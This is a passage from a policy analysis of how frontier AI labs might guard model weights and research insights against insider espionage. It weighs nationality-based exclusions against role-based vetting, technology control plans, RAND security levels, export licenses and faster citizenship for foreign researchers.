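A US-persons rule, the kind export law uses, would have let Alfozan in, and so would a ban on nationals of China, Russia and Iran. Only the broadest rule would clearly have excluded both him and Ding, and in the example lab that rule excluded 450 people.

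How much theft a nationality limit on sensitive roles would prevent depends on which roles count as sensitive. Ding took files about computing infrastructure, so he might have kept his access if the limit had covered only people who handle model weights. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the conference room where OpenAI found the device. Restricting what he could work on would have made little difference if he could still walk into that room.

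None of the three cases involves an allegation that a government threatened someone's relatives. Ding wanted to build a company, Li allegedly wanted to take files to a new job, and prosecutors describe Alfozan as the target of a friendly recruitment effort. That doesn't show that such threats are rare, because a frightened employee who copies one important file and stays at the lab may be much harder to catch than someone seeking investors for a company.

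### What data on convicted spies show

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a 2021 study by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, is the broadest count of spies by birthplace. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally favors more immigration. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born, and 12 were of unknown origin. In a given year, a foreign-born person was about six times as likely as a native-born American to be an identified spy (about 1 in 2.2 million compared with 1 in 13.1 million).

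That finding supports the advocates of limits, and it comes from an institution with no obvious interest in helping them. But it is a poor guide to theft from AI labs. The government was the victim in about 83 percent of the cases and companies in only 16 percent. The count also includes related crimes, and Mexico ranks second among the foreign countries of birth, though few people would consider Mexican intelligence the second-greatest threat to a lab like OpenAI.

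The foreign-born total also includes spies who were naturalized citizens, whom a citizens-only rule would not have stopped. Alexander Yuk Ching Ma, for example, was born in Hong Kong, became a US citizen and joined the CIA. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to pass secrets to China.

Native-born citizens with clearances have done some of the worst damage. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow for years, and Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, sold secrets to China. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, born in New York, both spied for the Soviet Union. *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 study by the Defense Department's personnel security researchers, examined 173 Americans who had spied since 1947. It found that naturalized citizens and people with foreign ties made up a larger share of offenders after 1990,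 although most offenders were still native-born. Because the study covers only Americans, it can't show whether foreigners are more likely to spy, but it does show that citizenship and a clearance don't guarantee loyalty.

*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), a study by law professor Andrew Kim, examined trade-secret cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors used against Ding. About half of the defendants since 2009 had Chinese names. About one in five Asian defendants were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for others. Citizenship can't be determined from names, and some defendants who were never proved guilty may have committed the crime. Still, the difference suggests that investigators may have been quicker to suspect Asian scientists.

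These numbers count only people the authorities caught or accused. If the FBI looks hardest at Chinese-born engineers, it will find more of the thieves among them and miss more of the others. The data may also miss well-trained spies, and will not include a hacker in Shanghai who breaks in without inside help. The sixfold difference is therefore a rough starting point for an estimate.

### How much insider theft each rule might stop

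The example lab has 340 native-born citizens, 210 naturalized citizens, 150 green card holders and 300 people on visas. Suppose every foreign-born researcher, whatever their citizenship, is six times as likely to steal secrets as a native-born one. If each native-born researcher counts as one unit of risk, the lab's total risk is 340 + (660 × 6) = 4,300 units.

| Rule | People excluded | Units of risk removed | Share of insider risk |
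|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citizens only | 450 | 2,700 | 63% |
| US persons only | 300 | 1,800 | 42% |
| No nationals of listed countries | 180 | 1,080 | 25% |

For the 100 sensitive roles, a citizens-only rule would also remove 63 percent of the risk, but it would displace only 45 people.

The lab would presumably replace the people it lost, and their replacements would carry some risk too. If it filled all 450 vacancies with native-born Americans, the citizens-only rule would cut insider risk by 52 percent instead of 63 percent. This result also assumes that foreign-born researchers are six times as likely to steal. If they were only twice as likely, the cut would be 27 percent, and if they were no more likely, it would be zero.

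The rule would stop at most 68 percent of insider theft, even if native-born Americans never stole anything, because 210 of the 660 foreign-born researchers are citizens and would keep their access.

A ban on listed countries could prevent more theft than the table indicates if most of the danger comes from those countries. In the extreme case where every dishonest non-citizen is a national of one of them, excluding 180 people would prevent as much theft as excluding 450. If prosecutors prove that Alfozan was spying, his case would be a reason not to assume this.

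### Hackers and recruited citizens

Insiders account for only part of the theft risk, because hackers often don't need an insider's help. Nobody knows how large that part is, but if it were half, the citizens-only rule with replacements would reduce the total risk by about 26 percent.

AI Frontiers describes several methods that would work just as well against a lab staffed entirely by Americans. Attackers could tamper with hardware before the lab bought it, or learn about a model from a building's power use. They could also ask a public model enough questions to train a smaller one to imitate it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told the publication in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

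A foreign service that lost its sources among foreign staff would also have more reason to approach citizens. The calculations above assume that it wouldn't, so they probably overstate the benefit of a nationality limit over several years. A limit that didn't stop espionage would still have some value, because recruiting a replacement takes time and the new recruit may demand more money or report the approach to the FBI.

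### One agent among 1,000 foreign employees

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 foreign nationals and one is working for a foreign government. A ban on foreign nationals would remove the agent and 999 innocent people. With ten agents, it would still remove 990 innocent people.

The lab could instead try a screening test, such as an interview combined with checks on money and travel. If the test detected 90 percent of agents and wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent people, it would flag about 50 innocent employees. Someone it flagged would therefore have less than a 2 percent chance of being the agent. This is a base-rate problem, because when spies are this rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

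The lab could give a second test to the people flagged by the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 50 to two or three, but the chance of catching the agent would also fall, to 81 percent. In practice, the two tests might make the same mistakes. An employee with an unusual family history could fail both for the same innocent reason, while a trained agent could pass both.

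Real tests may be much worse than this one. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through a similar example with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people. With a higher threshold for flagging someone, the test would flag only 39 innocent people but catch only two spies.

Flagged employees don't have to lose their jobs. The lab could look more closely at those 50 people, or keep them away from the weights for a month, and then let nearly all of them return to their work. A ban excludes people without this kind of review. But a test can't detect pressure that hasn't happened yet. If nobody approaches Mei's parents until next year, she will pass this year's test honestly.

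### How very high stakes change the answer

A ban could be worthwhile even if it excludes many innocent people, because a single theft might do enormous harm. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the answer depends on the size of that harm.

Suppose the one agent has a 20 percent chance of stealing the lab's best model. If the lab imposes a ban, the foreign government still has a 10 percent chance of getting the model by hacking or by recruiting a citizen. The ban therefore lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each researcher lost costs the lab $5 million in delays and recruitment. Losing 1,000 would then cost $5 billion.

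If the harm from a theft is only the $200 million that the stolen model would have cost to train, the ban would prevent an expected loss of $20 million, far too little to justify it. The ban breaks even when a theft would do $50 billion of harm. At $1 trillion, it would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion, 20 times its cost. Someone who believes, as Arnold does, that theft could help give China a lasting monopoly on power would put the harm higher still, and would consider excluding 999 innocent researchers regrettable but acceptable.

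A ban is harder to justify if the lab can screen researchers instead. The test that catches 90 percent of agents would lower the chance of theft by 9 percentage points while removing about 51 people. A full ban would lower it by one more point but remove another 949 researchers, at a cost of about $4.7 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if a theft would do roughly $475 billion of harm or more. If the test caught only one agent in five, like the stricter polygraph, that threshold would fall to a little over $60 billion. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when a theft would do great harm and the lab has no good way to spot an agent.

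High stakes also make losing researchers more harmful, because their loss could help China catch up just as a theft could. Suppose losing 1,000 researchers made China 10 percentage points more likely to catch up, because the lab slowed down and some of them joined Chinese companies. That would cancel the ban's whole benefit, however large the harm. At stakes this high, the $5 million per researcher hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether preventing thefts lowers China's chance of catching up more than losing researchers raises it.

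Nobody has measured how much theft nationality limits would prevent at a frontier lab, or how much they would slow its research. But the slowdown depends heavily on how many people are restricted. Excluding 1,000 researchers could plausibly slow a lab enough to affect the race with China. Moving 45 people out of sensitive roles and into other research probably would not, so a limit that narrow could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a little theft.

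## Vetting people and limiting access by role

A lab can restrict access without sorting its staff by citizenship. It can assess how much damage someone in a given job could do, then look at the conduct and ties of the person who holds it. Federal agencies base the depth of their vetting on how much harm someone in the position could cause, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. A security clearance also requires citizenship, but a lab guarding unclassified work doesn't have to add that requirement.

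### What a technology control plan contains

Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have employed foreign researchers around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, the written procedures that BIS expects when a company applies for a license for a foreign employee. In July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security that every frontier lab should have such a plan if its foreign staff might come across controlled information.

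BIS looks for six parts, which a lab might fill in like this:

- management commitment, so that someone has the authority to refuse a star researcher
- physical security, such as locked rooms for teams that work on listed chip technology
- information security, which controls who can open which files and systems
- personnel screening, which decides who gets access in the first place
- training, so that Oliver's colleagues know what they can't sketch on a whiteboard in front of him
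- self-evaluation, in which the lab checks whether people follow the plan

Information security needs the most adaptation. An aircraft company can log who opened a stored drawing, but an AI lab would need to log questions and answers, as Khawam and Schnabel recommend. These logs would deter misuse and give the lab a record if it had to report a violation to the government. They would also collect the most dangerous answers in one place, so the lab would have to guard the logs as closely as the tests that produced those answers.

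Someone like Mei still needs a license even with a plan, although BIS can make the plan's safeguards a condition of approval. The plan's main benefit is keeping such cases few, so most foreign employees can do their work without a license.

### Three tiers of checks

Khawam and Schnabel would screen employees according to what they can access. Most employees, including engineers who maintain the billing system, would face only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a search for their names on the government's lists of restricted parties.

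Employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with hacking or weapons, would also face a review of their contacts with certain countries. If Oliver ran the hacking tests, the lab would ask about his travel, business interests and foreign connections.

The strictest checks would apply to the few people who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. These people would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The lab would judge the results by standards adapted from SEAD-4, the guidelines for security clearances, including those on foreign influence and financial problems. Julien, the French researcher, could never get a clearance, but he could pass this check and work with the weights.

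The proposal has two weak points. It focuses on foreign persons because export law restricts them. If a lab vetted only them, Wei and Priya could handle the weights without any review of their ties, since both are US persons. A system based on potential damage should vet everyone in the same job. The middle tier could also grow very large, because nearly every researcher at a frontier lab may need to query unreleased models. A lab could keep it smaller by reserving the contacts review for people who use versions without the normal safeguards.

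### The "substantive contacts" test

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which applies to foreign companies that lawfully receive US military technology and employ people from other countries, such as a Canadian parts maker with an Iranian-born engineer. A US lab can use the same review in its own screening, but passing it wouldn't exempt an employee in San Francisco from any license requirement.

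Under the text in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, a company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have employees sign nondisclosure agreements and screen them for substantive contacts with restricted countries. These contacts include:

- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
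- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a home there
- a salary or other regular payments from it
- anything else that suggests the employee might pass the technology on

The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but under the rule an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, is presumed to pose a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

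The department adopted the test in 2011 over several objections. Federal Register (2011) records that one commenter criticized the whole concept of substantive contacts. A large US aerospace company wanted to return to the pre-1999 rules, which required no extra license for such employees. The department considered and rejected that option.

The same section keeps a simpler test based on nationality. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the technology without a contacts review if they meet some other conditions. The contacts test is a fallback for companies whose domestic laws prevent them from using that list.

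AI labs would have to rewrite the test before using it. Mei's phone calls to her parents are continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so she would be presumed to be a risk. Taken literally, the test would create the same presumption about everyone on her team, because they work with her. Questions about money, business and contact with officials would be more useful. A question about business ties might have exposed Linwei Ding's dealings with the Chinese company that was recruiting him while he copied Google's files, although he could have lied.

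The choice of countries matters too. A list limited to China, Russia and Iran would have missed the contact with a Saudi royal that prosecutors describe in the Alfozan case.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from frontier labs, has drafted a more detailed system. The group wants the labs to be able to reach security level 5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, assigns every position at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodians of the weights.

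All employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire but checked only against sources a private company can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, investigators would also interview the employee and references. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Under Khawam and Schnabel's proposal, by contrast, most employees would answer no questions like those on the Private SF-86.

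Employees' obligations would also increase with the level. From level 3, they would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 would add notice of travel, and level 5 would add restrictions that continue after the person leaves the lab. Only level 5 staff could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone.

The draft does not require employees to be citizens, but it leaves open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. This is a serious gap for companies whose researchers mostly come from abroad. Investigators can easily look up court records in California or call a former manager in Seattle, but they may find it much harder to verify 20 years of someone's life in Chengdu or Tehran. If the standard requires the same amount of evidence for everyone, some people could fail only because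 investigators can't get their records.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, has opposed an all-citizen workforce. In *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that many non-citizens may hold positions the labs can't refill. Thiergart wanted the country to treat as an asset "anybody who wants to be on Team USA" and can pass new kinds of checks.

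Because private vetting will miss some spies, the draft also includes controls that don't depend on vetting. At least two people, including a level 5 custodian, would have to authorize any operation on the weights. Only tested and approved code could run where the weights are. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop the weights from leaving even if every other defense failed.

The draft doesn't specify the limit, but if a system could send out only one gigabyte a day, for example, it would take about five and a half years to send out a two-terabyte set of weights and less than two minutes to send out a one-megabyte document explaining how to train the model.

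### Why knowledge is harder to confine than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) follows up RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights. It covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It draws on 20 experts and sets out five levels of protection for these insights, parallel to the levels for weights.

Weights are files, and a lab at RAND's second level or above keeps them only on servers. But an insight can exist in code, chat messages, slides and several people's memories at once. Some of the most valuable are also short. Workshop participants said an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call.

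An insight can also remain useful for longer than a stolen model. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who learned such a method could apply it to several generations of models. But unlike someone with stolen weights, the thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit.

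RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, including six that were not in its study of model weights. Two of these six are the risk from former employees and elicitation, in which someone draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation. The experts considered human intelligence the biggest threat and thought that even an amateur could exploit a former employee. Computer controls can do little about either problem.

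RAND's main recommendation is to divide sensitive work into compartments, which limits how much any one person knows. At the second security level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level makes the compartments formal and adds background checks for new hires in sensitive jobs, random workspace inspections, and software that flags unusual behavior.

At the fourth level, no one can reach the most sensitive insights alone. Staff must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and take compulsory vacations so that a substitute might notice something wrong. The lab also searches people as they leave secure areas. It can give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. A planted agent at this level should be able to learn about only one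 area of research.

The first four levels have no nationality test. The fifth limits the insights it protects to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. RAND's overview of its measures for weights contains no such rule. The new rule's heading allows "an equivalent verification process", which might permit a different kind of vetting, but its description is restrictive. Staff at this level might also have to live on site.

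Thiergart and RAND differ on compartments. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme separation typical of government programs would reduce the labs' productivity too much. RAND accepts that the loss becomes noticeable at the third level and severe above it. Its experts mostly agreed that strong measures were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense. The answer may vary by project, because protecting a training trick that competitors will discover in six weeks doesn't justify separating teams that need each other's results.

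### Measures that work on any insider

Some of these measures restrict every employee in a role equally, while others formally apply to everyone but burden people with ties abroad more.

| Measure | Effect on foreign-born staff |
|---|---|
| Two people must approve work on the weights | Same as for everyone |
| Limit on how fast data can leave | Same as for everyone |
| Compartments for research | Same as for everyone |
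| Compulsory vacations and exit searches | Same as for everyone |
| Software that flags unusual behavior | Same, unless it treats foreign travel as a warning sign |
| Reporting foreign contacts and travel | More to report for people with family abroad |
| Review of substantive contacts | May exclude people with ordinary family ties |
| National security clearance | Generally excludes all non-citizens |

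A lab should start with the measures at the top of the table because they also work against an American who wants money or has a job offer from a competitor. They do less against someone who leaves with an idea in their head, although compartments limit how many ideas that person learns. Vetting is more useful in that case because a lab can't stop people from sharing what they remember and has to rely on choosing trustworthy people.

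### What the labs do now

The labs have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times investigation, OpenAI's offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

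Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company's description doesn't include the vetting questions, how many applicants fail, or whether family abroad counts against them.

OpenAI's experience shows how much a lab can improve its security before it considers anyone's nationality. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that most of the code sat in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

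OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, doubts such efforts can go far enough, and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

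Internal AI tools can undo these restrictions. RAND warns that a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee information from a compartment that the employee can't enter. A lab therefore has to limit what the assistant can read according to who is asking.

### How the national laboratories handle foreign researchers

The Energy Department's national laboratories have long done secret work while employing an international research staff. Under the department's Order 142.3B, a laboratory must review and approve foreign nationals before they get access to its nonpublic sites, information or technology, even for unclassified work. The review covers the person and the subject of the research. Nationals of countries the department considers sensitive undergo extra counterintelligence checks.

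Congress has since tightened the rules at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which already reviewed foreign researchers individually. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 generally bars citizens of China, Russia and some other countries from the laboratories' nonpublic areas unless they receive a waiver. After a serious theft, the government could impose a similar nationality rule on AI labs, even if the labs already vet researchers individually.

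AI labs and national laboratories increasingly work together. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that such partnerships give attackers more ways in because the partners' security is uneven. For a planned system that would share scientific data with companies and universities, CSIS recommends verifying users' identities and keeping the most sensitive data inside the national laboratories.

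### California law and the limits of private vetting

Most frontier labs are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks. A lab that hires an outside firm to investigate Mei for a job must tell her in writing what the inquiry will cover and get her written permission. She can also ask for a copy of the report.

Those rights protect her from mistakes, such as a report that confuses her with someone of the same name. They also create a problem for counterintelligence, because a spy could learn from the report what investigators had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override only the procedural requirements that cause the conflict, and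 only for defined sensitive AI jobs.

Monitoring employees after hiring also raises legal questions. Thiergart and colleagues have not determined whether their proposals are feasible under California's privacy law or Illinois's biometric data law.

Even if the law weren't an obstacle, a lab wouldn't know what the government knows. It can check Mei's degrees and call her references, but it can't tell whether a reference works for a foreign intelligence service. The SL5 draft concedes that private vetting may never be good enough against the most capable states. It suggests that labs might need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement with the government, or a new law.

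### The help promised in Memorandum 11

President Trump offered some of that help in June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic's models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, along with threat intelligence, joint security exercises and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The memorandum doesn't require participating labs to adopt defense contractors' citizenship rules.

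In the vetting process Khawam and Schnabel describe, the government would check an employee against its own intelligence and give the lab a recommendation about access, without disclosing the reasons. This would address the labs' lack of their own intelligence on employees and reduce the conflict with California law, since the sensitive material would stay with the government.

It would also make errors harder to correct. If an agency advised against giving Mei access, she and the lab might not learn why. Applicants for clearances can contest a denial before an administrative judge. The memorandum creates no such process, and it gives nobody a right to sue over how agencies carry it out.

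The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. It isn't clear whether any agency has since helped a lab vet its employees. The agencies could have met the deadline without offering that help, because the memorandum lists it only as a possibility. They also have good reasons not to publicize any help they gave. In November, Anthropic presented its vetting to the Financial Times as its own work.

### When vetting becomes exclusion by origin

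Individual vetting can exclude as many people as a nationality ban if it treats ordinary family ties as disqualifying. In the example of the lab with 1,000 researchers, 100 people hold the most sensitive roles. A ban would remove the 18 who are nationals of listed countries, mostly China. Another 21 are naturalized citizens. If 40 percent of them came from listed countries, as in the example's non-citizen group, about eight more people might have relatives there. A contacts test that rejected everyone who regularly calls family there could therefore remove about 26 people.

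If the test rejected only people with undisclosed payments, business interests or contact with officials, it might remove one or two. On paper, both versions would look like individual vetting.

Security staff have a strong incentive to choose stricter vetting. Approving a future spy may end an official's career, but an official who rejects an honest researcher will probably never learn of the mistake. Clearance adjudicators must resolve doubts in favor of security, and a lab that adopts their standards could pick up the same habit.

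A lab could guard against this by requiring a written reason for each rejection, based on the person's conduct or specific ties, and by having someone outside the security team review the decision. It could also compare failure rates by country of origin. A higher rate for people born in China wouldn't prove bias, since Chinese intelligence may well target them more often. But if nearly all of them failed, the lab would need to find out whether its reviewers were weighing individual circumstances at all.

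People the lab rejects could still use the weights through software that prevents copying, and the lab could review their cases again after a fixed period.

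## Citizenship, licenses and exemptions for foreign researchers

The government could keep citizenship as a test but change whom it excludes. It could naturalize researchers sooner, exempt allies' nationals, and issue export licenses faster or for whole groups. These reforms would help different people, and the Manhattan Project tried versions of several of them.

### What faster citizenship would require

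Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that top foreign recruits should have an "accelerated pathway to citizenship". She called them a "national strategic asset", according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*.

Under the U.S. Code, most applicants for citizenship must live in the United States for five years after getting a green card and be physically present for at least half of that time. They must also show good moral character and attachment to the principles of the Constitution. Changing these requirements would take an act of Congress.

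The code has an exception for people who make an "extraordinary contribution" to national security or intelligence work. Such a person can become a citizen after one year's residence if the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the immigration service agree. The exception also waives the usual bar on recent members of communist parties, which could matter for some Chinese scientists. But it covers only five people a year nationwide. The example lab of 1,000 researchers has 150 green card holders, enough to fill the national quota for 30 years. Congress could raise the cap and state that AI research qualifies, which would be a smaller change than creating a new program.

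Congress has shortened the wait for citizenship before, for much less serious reasons. In December 2005 it cut the wait from five years to three for people of extraordinary ability who needed citizenship to represent the United States at an international event. Officials had to decide those cases within 30 days. The provision was law for two days, during which the Canadian-born ice dancer Tanith Belbin became a citizen. She won a silver medal at the next Winter Olympics.

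Military service is the most generous existing route to citizenship. Under the U.S. Code's *Naturalization through active-duty service in the Armed Forces*, a person who serves honorably during a designated period of hostilities needs no minimum period of residence, and no green card if they enlist inside the United States. President George W. Bush opened the current period in 2002, backdated it to September 11, 2001, and set no end date. The government can revoke this citizenship if the person leaves the forces under other than honorable conditions before serving five years.

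The US military normally enlists only citizens and green card holders, so this route offers little to Mei, the hypothetical Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa. But from 2009 to 2016, the Pentagon ran a program that recruited more than 10,000 foreigners with temporary visas or similar status for their medical or language skills. Officials then grew worried about infiltration and added background checks, which left many recruits waiting for years. A fast path for AI researchers could stall in the same way if Congress shortened the residence period without funding enough investigators.

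### How long citizenship takes now

Naturalization has become much slower in the past year. Border Crossing Law's *N-400 Processing Time (Application for Naturalization)* compares the processing times the government publishes for 90 offices. At the typical office, the time to finish 80% of cases rose from 11 months in November 2025 to 15½ months in November 2026.

*Legal immigration in numbers* (Esterline, 2026) found that the US government completed 19,562 naturalization cases in August 2026, down from 78,923 a year earlier, and that the share it denied rose from 9 percent to more than 21 percent. *Naturalization Trends* (the National Foundation for American Policy, 2026) found a similar rise in the denial rate, from 8.3 percent in May 2024 to 18.1 percent in May 2026.

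Despite those rates, officials are rejecting fewer people. By Esterline's figures, denials fell from about 7,100 in August 2025 to about 4,100 in August 2026, while approvals fell from about 72,000 to 15,000. An applicant today is more likely to be left waiting for a decision than to be denied.

Some of the slowdown came from a pause on applications by people from 39 countries. WYSU (2026) reports that the administration imposed the pause after an Afghan national was accused of shooting two National Guard members. It covered Iran, where Shirin, the invented Canadian researcher, was born, but not China. In June 2026, courts threw out the memos behind the pause, but completions were still very low in August.

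A researcher on a visa also has to get a green card before the five years begin, and people born in China or India must wait for one. According to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026), applicants born in mainland China could proceed that month in the top employment category, which includes outstanding researchers, only if their case dated from before June 2023. The cutoff for applicants born in India was October 2022. In the second category, the cutoff for China was September 2021, and no green cards were available for applicants born in India. Applicants born in Britain had no queue in either category.

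| Stage | Oliver, born in Britain | Mei, born in China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queue for a green card in the top category | None | About 3 years |
| Residence after the green card | 5 years | 5 years |
| Decision on the citizenship application | About 1¼ years | About 1¼ years |
| **Total** | **More than 6 years** | **More than 9 years** |

These totals leave out the time needed to prepare and process the green card application. Mei's wait could also be longer than three years, since the cutoff shows only how long people now at the front of the queue have waited.

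Even if Congress cut the residence period to one year, Oliver would still need more than two years to become a citizen, and Mei more than five. Many AI systems that are secret today will be obsolete by then.

### Why a faster green card may help more

Mei would no longer need export licenses from the day she received a green card. Citizenship would add only the ability to apply for a clearance, or to keep her job if a rule restricted it to citizens. If the government relies on export controls, as it did in June 2026, faster green cards would help more researchers than faster citizenship.

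In the example lab, a citizens-only rule excludes 450 people. If faster naturalization made all 150 green card holders citizens, the rule would still exclude the 300 on visas.

IFP has proposed ways to get researchers green cards sooner. The government could issue more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but nobody received. It could also add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of occupations with a recognized shortage of American workers. Employers filling those jobs can skip much of the process of proving that no qualified American is available. Esterline reports that for other jobs, the Labor Department's review of the employer's application alone took 336 days in October 2026, down from 501 in May. Schedule A wouldn't shorten the queue for people born in China, because it doesn't add green cards.

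Recent policy has made a green card harder to get. In May 2026 the US immigration service, USCIS, announced in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’* (2026) that people in the country temporarily must return home to apply, "except in extraordinary circumstances". A week later the government played this down as a reminder that officers have discretion, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs green card applicants to undergo adjustment of status*. If enforced as first announced, the policy would be a security problem for a frontier lab, because it could force Mei, who knows the lab's secrets, to spend weeks or months in China within easy reach of its security services.

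Labs that sponsor green cards face legal risks. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favored visa holders over American workers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*, reports that the company allegedly left jobs used for green card sponsorship off its careers website and required paper applications for them. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but critics of a faster path to green cards can use it to argue that OpenAI wants cheaper or more convenient hiring, whatever it says about national security.

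### Exemptions for allies

The civilian export rules (EAR) already favor allies through license exceptions for nationals of partner countries, as Just Security notes. One of them, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers about three dozen countries, including Britain, France, Japan and, since 2018, India. This exception requires its own paperwork and excludes some sensitive items.

At the example lab, 180 of the 300 visa holders come from countries that aren't on the list of security threats. If export controls covered all of the lab's research and all 180 qualified for an exception, the lab would have to apply for 120 licenses instead of 300. Most of those 120 would be for Chinese researchers.

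The military export rules (ITAR) have a different kind of exemption for Britain and Australia. Since September 2024, it has let approved companies in those countries and the US exchange much unclassified military technology without a license, apart from a list of excluded items. It applies to companies, so it could help a lab with a London office, such as Google DeepMind, if that office took on defense work and got approval. It does little for Oliver in San Francisco, who might need a license to see a missile drawing there but could receive the same drawing without one as an employee of an approved company in London.

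The State Department could fix this by extending the exemption to British and Australian employees of approved US companies. The department already lets many foreign companies that hold US military technology share it with employees from NATO countries. Under that rule, an approved Canadian manufacturer may be able to show Julien, the French researcher, US military technology that a US lab can't.

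None of these exemptions covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained researchers. Since the law treats showing Mei a design as exporting it to China, an exemption for her nationality would amount to trusting the Chinese government with the design. Britain has its own export controls and shares intelligence with the US, so American officials can ask it to investigate a leak, but they can't expect the same help from China. Because the exemptions are based on nationality, they don't account for how trustworthy Mei herself is.

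### Quicker licenses, and licenses for groups

Licensing is the only one of these tools that involves reviewing the individual, so it is the best hope for Chinese researchers who don't have green cards. Its weakness is that the Commerce Department requires a separate application for each person, tied to a particular technology and job.

The department could instead approve a lab's whole program. The lab would submit its technology control plan, its vetting standards and a list of the employees it wanted to include. Officials could check the names against intelligence files, remove anyone who worried them, and let the others move between projects without new applications. The example lab would still need 120 background checks, but it would have to argue the purpose of each project only once.

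The government has already used group permissions for foreign staff. The January 2025 rule on model weights and the second Anthropic letter of June 2026 both exempted a company's foreign employees as a group. When the Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced chip technology in September 2024, it issued general licenses that let companies continue some sharing with foreign staff. These precedents show that officials can write a group license, though not that such licenses are safe.

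A less ambitious reform would keep individual licenses but make them faster and broader. Officials could promise a decision within 30 days for employees who had already passed a lab's strictest vetting, and let a license cover a field of research instead of one product. Just Security wants the agencies to publish a framework for when access needs a license, so labs don't have to guess from orders sent to a single company. IFP asks for similar guidance for foreign inventors, some of whom avoid founding defense startups because they can't tell whether export rules restrict their work with technology they created.

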